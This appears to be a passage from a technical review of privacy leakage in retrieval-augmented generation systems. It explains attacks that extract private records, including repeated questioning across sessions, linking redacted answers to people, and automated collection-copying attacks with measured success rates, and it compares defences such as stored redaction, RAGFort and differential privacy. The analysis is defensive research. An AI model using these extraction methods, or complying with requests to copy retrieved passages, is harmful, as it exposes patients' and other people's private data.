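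The constraints selected can also vary, because the wording of a question can affect how they rank. The patient-name rule could be selected for a passage at turn 1 but not when the same passage is retrieved again at turn 2.

Both problems have fairly simple remedies. The software could keep a list of everything it has masked in a passage and mask those items every time the passage returns, whatever the redacting model finds later. It could also keep applying a rule for the rest of the conversation once that rule has applied. These changes would stop the protection from weakening between turns, but they would mask some text unnecessarily. Extraction suits them better than rephrasing, because it produces a list of words that the software can store. With rephrasing, the software would have to save and reuse the rewritten passage. Neither remedy would help with an item that the redacting model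 missed at turn 1, or prevent leaks that arise from combining separate answers.

### What clearing the history can do

A developer might instead give the answering model no history, which would make each message a first message. Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, measured how this affects a related kind of leak, in which a model reveals personal details it memorised in training. They held ten-turn conversations with three older open models whose training data included the Enron emails. The attacker began with the opening words of a real email and then asked for contact details. The retrieved passages came from Wikipedia and contained none of the target details, and the researchers counted a detail only if it was absent from the model's input at that turn.

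With retrieval on, keeping the full history led to 3.6 to 4.9 times as many disclosures as clearing it after every turn. Keeping only one previous turn was about as bad as keeping all of them. Shortening the history may therefore help little unless the developer removes it completely, which would make follow-up questions hard to answer. Some details leaked even when the history was cleared after every turn.

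These results come from models that predate modern chat training and concern memorised text, so they do not predict how often retrieved documents would leak. But if a hospital has trained its answering model on patient records, the results from Khaderi and colleagues suggest that the model might reveal more of those records in a conversation that keeps its history than in reply to the same messages sent separately.

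## What can an attacker piece together from many separate questions?

Prompt-leaking attacks try to make a model print the text in its prompt. An attacker can also ask many ordinary-looking questions, in separate conversations or from separate accounts, and combine the answers. Each answer may satisfy every constraint while helping to reveal information that the constraints should have protected. In the simplest case, which *SD-RAG* lists among its limitations, the attacker already knows something about the records and needs only one answer.

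### Linking an answer to a person

The paper's example is a police database that must hide the names of people who committed minor offences. The attacker knows, from an outside source or from earlier questions, that the database contains only one John Doe, and asks which minor offence he committed. The system answers that a man did not pay for his parking spot. The attacker can then be fairly sure that the man is John Doe.

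Here, the search ran on the unredacted text and found the passage through the name, which the redacting model then correctly removed. The answer contains no witness word and would get a privacy score of 1.

The attacker's confidence depends on how reliably the search finds the right record. Suppose the database covers 100 people, each with a different offence. Before asking, the attacker has no reason to think the parking offence is more than 1% likely to be John Doe's. If the search finds his record 80% of the time and a random other person's record otherwise, the answer raises that probability to 80%. The attacker can also ask the same question about an invented person. If the parking offence comes up again, the name probably had little effect on the search.

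The attacker learns which record a name retrieves. Because retrieval depends on the original text, this can reveal more than the redacted text contains, even though a long conversation about a fixed redacted text alone could not.

One remedy is to build the search index from redacted text, so that a hidden name no longer matches anything. Staff allowed to look up patients by name would then need a separate index. The attacker could still search for another detail, such as the street where John Doe parked.

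Several harmless details can identify someone too. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, and separate answers reveal the ward, age group and month of admission of a patient with a rare infection. With ten wards, eight age groups and twelve months, all evenly and independently distributed, the expected number of patients who match is

$$\frac{1000}{10\times8\times12}\approx1.04$$

A colleague or neighbour who knows who was in hospital that month could probably name her. A constraint to hide anything that identifies a patient might not prevent this, because SD-RAG redacts the passages for each question separately, with no record of what earlier answers revealed.

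### Asking for the same passage again

Repeated questions can also reveal items that the redaction missed. The 71% chance of exposure after five retrievals in one conversation is the same if the attacker opens a new conversation for each question. The table extends that calculation to more retrievals and adds a case where some mistakes are random and others repeat, which is more likely than all mistakes being of one kind. In that case, the model always misses 10% of items and misses each of the others 13.3% of the time, which again averages 22%.

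| Retrievals of the passage | Independent misses | Mixture | Same misses every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| 5 | 71% | 56% | 22% |
| 10 | 92% | 78% | 22% |
| 20 | 99% | 95% | 22% |

These figures are an illustration. The 22% comes from extraction's privacy score under attack, which counts broken constraints per answer, not misses per retrieval.

An attacker who compares several redactions also learns which details the hospital considers secret. If one answer says that HIDDEN received flucloxacillin and another says that Anna Rossi did, the attacker learns her name and confirms that it was restricted. If rephrased versions omit different details, the attacker can merge them into something close to the original.

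Storing one redacted version of each passage would prevent this. All users would have to receive the same version, because an attacker could get around a list of masked items that lasts for only one conversation by opening a new one. If redaction missed 22% of 1,000 restricted items, the stored versions would expose 220, however often anyone asked. Redacting afresh at each retrieval would expose about 710 after five retrievals of every passage, under the independence assumption. Storage doesn't protect those 220, but staff can check the stored versions and correct them permanently.

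Storing redactions gives up some of the flexibility that led the Pavia team to redact late. As a compromise, the redacting model could start from the stored version and remove more text for each question, but never restore any. The answers could then differ, but together they would contain no text beyond the stored version.

SAGE, a more ambitious form of advance processing, rewrites an entire collection before indexing, so that searches never use the original. Qi and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $217 and take more than ten days for 112,000 medical conversations, and would cost about $6,100 for 517,000 Enron emails. Masking a few words per passage should cost less, since the model has much less text to write.

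### Copying a whole collection

Some attackers want to extract as much of the collection as possible, perhaps to build a competing service. *The Good and the Bad* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (Zhenting Qi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the basic attack. One part of the attacker's message steers the search towards a subject, and another tells the model to reproduce what the search found. Later attacks choose the subjects automatically, often using earlier answers to decide what to ask next.

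In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues gave each of six attacks 200 messages and measured how much it collected in total:

$$\text{cumulative leakage}=\frac{\text{distinct passages leaked}}{k\times200}$$

Here $k$ is the number of passages the software retrieves per message, so the denominator is the maximum number of passages that 200 messages could retrieve. The highest result was 88.3%, from the PoR attack on company emails with Gemini 3 Flash. If $k$ were 5, that would be 883 passages, which is most of a small collection but less than 1% of one with 100,000 passages.

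The share of messages that succeed can be a poor guide to this total. These are the percentages for four attacks on the company emails, with the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3:

| Attack | Messages that leaked | Distinct passages retrieved, as a share of the maximum | Cumulative leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGTB | 0.5 | 87.1 | 0.5 |
| DGEA | 98.0 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| PoR | 58.5 | 81.2 | 46.2 |
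| RAG-Thief | 98.5 | 66.0 | 65.3 |

DGEA succeeded with nearly every message but kept retrieving the same passages. PoR succeeded much less often but collected more than three times as much. Zhang, Dong and colleagues found that multiplying the first two percentages, which gives 47.5% for PoR, is a good approximation of the third. A defence can therefore reduce the total either by stopping the model from copying or by stopping the attacker from reaching new passages.

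Features that improve a RAG system can make it easier to copy. A rewriter that turned each question into several versions to widen the search increased the number of distinct passages that attacks reached, and it helped badly designed attacks the most. By contrast, in the two-turn experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, a rewriter reduced leakage from first messages because it removed the request to copy text. The effect depends on whether the rewriter narrows or expands a message. Across RAG designs, systems whose answers stayed closer to their sources also tended to leak more, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.83 on three collections.

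Qi and colleagues measured the retrieval stage on medical conversations, company emails, Harry Potter text and descriptions of Pokémon. They divided the number of distinct passages an attack retrieved by the total number it retrieved, counting repeats. If 100 questions retrieve 300 passages in total but only 60 distinct ones, the score is 20%. The table gives averages over the four collections, with and without requiring a minimum similarity between the question and a passage.

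| Attack | How it chooses what to ask | No defence | Minimum similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGEA | Computes text whose embedding is far from passages already obtained | 60.9 | 24.0 |
| R-EB | Computes text whose embedding is close to that of a random encyclopedia sentence | 56.9 | 28.7 |
| CopyBreak | Alternates between new subjects and text next to passages already obtained | 26.5 | 22.4 |
| IKEA | Asks natural questions and returns to subjects that worked | 24.5 | 31.3 |

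DGEA performed best here but poorly in *LeakDojo*, probably because it needs the same embedding model as its target. Qi and colleagues found that DGEA's performance dropped sharply when the two models differed, while natural-language attacks worked about equally well whether or not they matched. An outside attacker usually doesn't know which embedding model an application uses, so natural-language attacks are probably the greater threat.

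These attacks avoided passages they had already obtained but did little to avoid repeating their own questions. When Qi and colleagues made each new question differ from the earlier ones, every attack reached a larger share of distinct passages. With no defence in place, IKEA's share rose from 24.5% to 35.5%.

### Limits per answer and limits in total

A defence that makes each answer safer may give little protection against an attacker who can ask many questions. The table separates the effect on single answers from the effect on repeated questioning, for defences tested by Qi and colleagues or by Zhang, Dong and colleagues.

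| Defence | Effect on one answer | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that rejects suspicious questions | Nothing leaks if it rejects the question | Large for open requests to copy text, small for well-disguised ones |
| Minimum similarity | Fewer passages reach the model | Large for artificial questions, small for natural ones |
| Instruction not to reveal private text | Usually less copying | No limit on the number of passages an attacker can reach |
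| Summarising | Much less copying | No limit on the number of passages an attacker can reach |
| Filter that blocks answers with too much copied text | Close copies do not get through | Roughly halved the leakage from most disguised attacks |
| Rewriting the collection in advance (SAGE) | The original wording is unavailable | The original wording stays unavailable, but facts can accumulate |
| Paraphrasing sensitive parts for each question (VAGUE-GATE) | Moderately less similarity to the source | No fixed limit |

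Summarising shows most clearly that a defence can reduce what an attacker gets from each passage without reducing how many passages they reach. On a collection of Vietnamese medical questions, it cut the text overlap between the answers DGEA obtained and the retrieved passages from 99.0% to 12.9%. The share of distinct passages that DGEA retrieved hardly changed, going from 39.5% to 41.0%. Even a short summary may contain the most important fact, such as a diagnosis.

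IKEA's score rose when Qi and colleagues added the minimum-similarity threshold, although the threshold can only remove passages from a given search. The removed passages may also have dropped out of the denominator, or IKEA may have changed its questions in response to different answers. In either case, the higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean that more passages leaked. A threshold of 0.5 or more reduced nearly every attack's score to close to zero, but the system then failed to find many of the passages that ordinary questions needed.

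The two studies differ on how well a classifier works against IKEA. Qi and colleagues found it ineffective because the questions look harmless. In *LeakDojo*, a classifier cut IKEA's cumulative leakage on financial texts from 13.6% to 0.3%. The wording of the classifier's instructions may explain the difference, and a stricter classifier would presumably also reject more questions from honest users. When Zhang, Dong and colleagues combined IKEA's choice of subjects with a request disguised as a reasoning task, leakage rose to 52.0% with the classifier running. Adding the answer filter reduced it to 30.0%, still more than twice what IKEA alone obtained from an undefended system.

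SAGE did better than VAGUE-GATE in the tests by Qi and colleagues, with an average similarity of 53.1% between answers and retrieved text, but low similarity is a poor measure of selective disclosure. SAGE rewords the whole collection while trying to preserve its meaning, so a patient's diagnosis could survive the rewriting. VAGUE-GATE, much like SD-RAG, changes mainly the sensitive parts, so its answers should remain similar to the source even when it works perfectly.

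### Within a topic and across topics

An attacker can extend a collection of answers by repeatedly asking for more detail about the same subject, such as knee infections, or by using each answer to find a new subject. *RAGFort* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence with a separate component against each method.

One defence tries to make it harder to move between topics. It first groups the passages by topic, then trains a new embedding model that places the groups further apart, so a question about one topic is less likely to retrieve passages about another. Within a topic, a small model drafts the answer word by word, and a larger reference model takes over when the draft is too uncertain or too likely to reproduce sensitive text.

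They tested two extraction attacks on sets of 2,500 medical conversations, 2,000 company emails and 320 mathematics problems. A passage counted as recovered if an answer matched it closely in both wording and meaning. Averaged over the attacks, the collections and three models, the share of passages recovered, compared with no defence, was:

| Defence | Relative share recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
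| Re-ranking to keep only closely related passages | 0.91 |
| Summarising | 0.87 |
| RAGFort, protection within topics only | 0.83 |
| RAGFort, protection across topics only | 0.75 |
| RAGFort, both | 0.51 |

If the two components had worked independently, their combined figure would have been about 0.62 ($0.75\times0.83$). The actual figure was lower, which suggests that each component blocks a method the attacker would otherwise use to get around the other. The defence reduced the share of correct answers by at most 2.5 percentage points for any combination of model and collection.

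Unlike most of the other defences, RAGFort reduced the total measured leakage. On the medical conversations, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the RAG-Thief attack recovered 57.2% of passages without a defence and 28.0%, or about 700 conversations, with RAGFort. The tests used two attacks with a fixed number of attempts, so they don't show how much more would leak if the attacker continued. RAGFort also protects the collection as a whole, whereas a hospital needs to protect patients' names more than the name of an antibiotic.

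### Separating real details from general knowledge

An attacker who collects hundreds of answers has to work out which sentences come from the documents and which from the model's general knowledge. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated this step in *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry*. The attacker sends each question to both the RAG application and a language model without the documents. If a sentence in the RAG application's answer has no close match in the other model's answer, it probably came from the documents.

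For each sentence $R_i$ in the RAG answer, the method finds the most similar sentence $A_j$ in the ordinary answer:

$$S_i=\max_j\ \text{CosSim}(R_i,A_j)$$

A second model then checks whether the two sentences agree. This lowers the score for pairs such as "the drug is safe" and "the drug is unsafe", which share most of their words. A small neural network uses the adjusted score to classify the sentence.

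When the attacker doesn't know what the collection contains, the method starts with ten broad questions about different fields. It then makes the next round of questions more specific by adding details from the first answers. One attack can therefore work on a collection that mixes medicine, law and finance.

Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each collection and used 70% of the resulting data for training and the rest for testing. With Llama-3.1 8B, the method found 93.6% of the answer sentences that came from the medical collection, 95.7% of those from company emails and 80.0% of those from the mixed collection. These percentages are not shares of the documents in the database. The test was probably small, since the first two percentages match 29 out of 31 sentences and 22 out of 23.

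The method worked nearly as well when the RAG system summarised its passages, with scores of 93.3%, 87.5% and 78.2%. When the system checked the user's intention first, the scores were 83.4%, 88.7% and 80.6%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such defences can reduce the total amount of data leaked even when these scores stay high. If a defence lets only one private sentence through and the attacker spots it, the score is 100%, so the results don't show whether either defence limits the total.

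This method could help an attacker link separate answers from SD-RAG. It would identify the parking offence as a detail from a real record, even though the answer gives no name.

### What a guarantee over many questions requires

Attackers could later devise better questions against every defence above. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much the answers reveal about any one person's record, whatever the attacker asks or already knows. It requires the system to add enough randomness that its answers would be almost as likely if that record were missing.

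Let $D$ and $D'$ be two collections that differ only in one person's record, and let $M$ be the system that produces the answers. $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives more protection. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that John Doe's record is in the database. With $\varepsilon=1$, the answers can raise this to at most 2.7%. With $\varepsilon=10$, they could in principle raise it to 99.6%, so a budget of that size guarantees very little.

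Each answer uses up part of the budget. If $k$ answers each satisfy the definition with $\varepsilon$, simple addition gives a total of

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}}=k\varepsilon$$

Two hundred questions at 0.1 each would therefore cost 20. To keep the total at 1, the system could spend only 0.005 on each. A more careful calculation gives a lower total if the operator accepts a small probability $\delta$ that the limit fails:

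$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}}=\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta)}+k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$$

For the same 200 questions and $\delta=10^{-6}$, the total is about 9.5. The operator still has to decide what the system does when the budget runs out, such as stop answering or continue without the private documents. The count also has to cover all users together, because attackers can share answers or open several accounts. Honest users' questions therefore use up the same budget.

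The definition of differential privacy depends on what counts as one record. If a patient appears in 20 passages and the system protects each passage with a budget of 0.1, the guarantee for the patient weakens to a budget of 2. *SD-RAG*'s survey of earlier work describes a differentially private method that avoids this problem by treating a whole document, such as one patient's record, as the unit. The method applies the protection during both retrieval and answering.

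Chen and colleagues tried a simpler version, which adds random noise to the similarity scores used to choose passages. In preliminary tests, budgets below 1 made the retrieved documents irrelevant and the RAG system useless, so they used 1 and 10. With a budget of 1, their attack still found 92.9% of the sentences from the medical collection, 91.1% from the emails and 85.4% from the mixed collection. It found more of the mixed collection with the noise than without it. In one example, a question about law also retrieved a passage on preserving food, and the odd combination made the private material easier to spot.

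This is weak evidence against differential privacy, because noise in the ranking does not make the answers private. The answering model still receives the chosen passages word for word. If it quotes a sentence that appears only in John Doe's record, that output would be almost impossible without the record, so no reasonable $\varepsilon$ satisfies the definition. Even for the ranking alone, 30 questions with a budget of 1 each would total 30 if the budgets are simply added.

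A system that met the definition would have to limit how much any one record can influence the final text. For example, it could draft answers from many separate groups of records, count how many drafts agree, add some noise to that count, and release only what most of the drafts share. This might work for a nurse who asks which antibiotic the ward prefers, since dozens of records would support the same answer. It would fail for a question about the dose one patient received, because the correct answer depends on a single record.

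If the system stores a redacted collection and builds its search index from it, no number of questions could extract a name that the stored text doesn't contain. The system could still answer questions about individual patients. But redaction protects only the details it removes, so a colleague who already knows a patient's ward, age and month of admission could still work out who she is.
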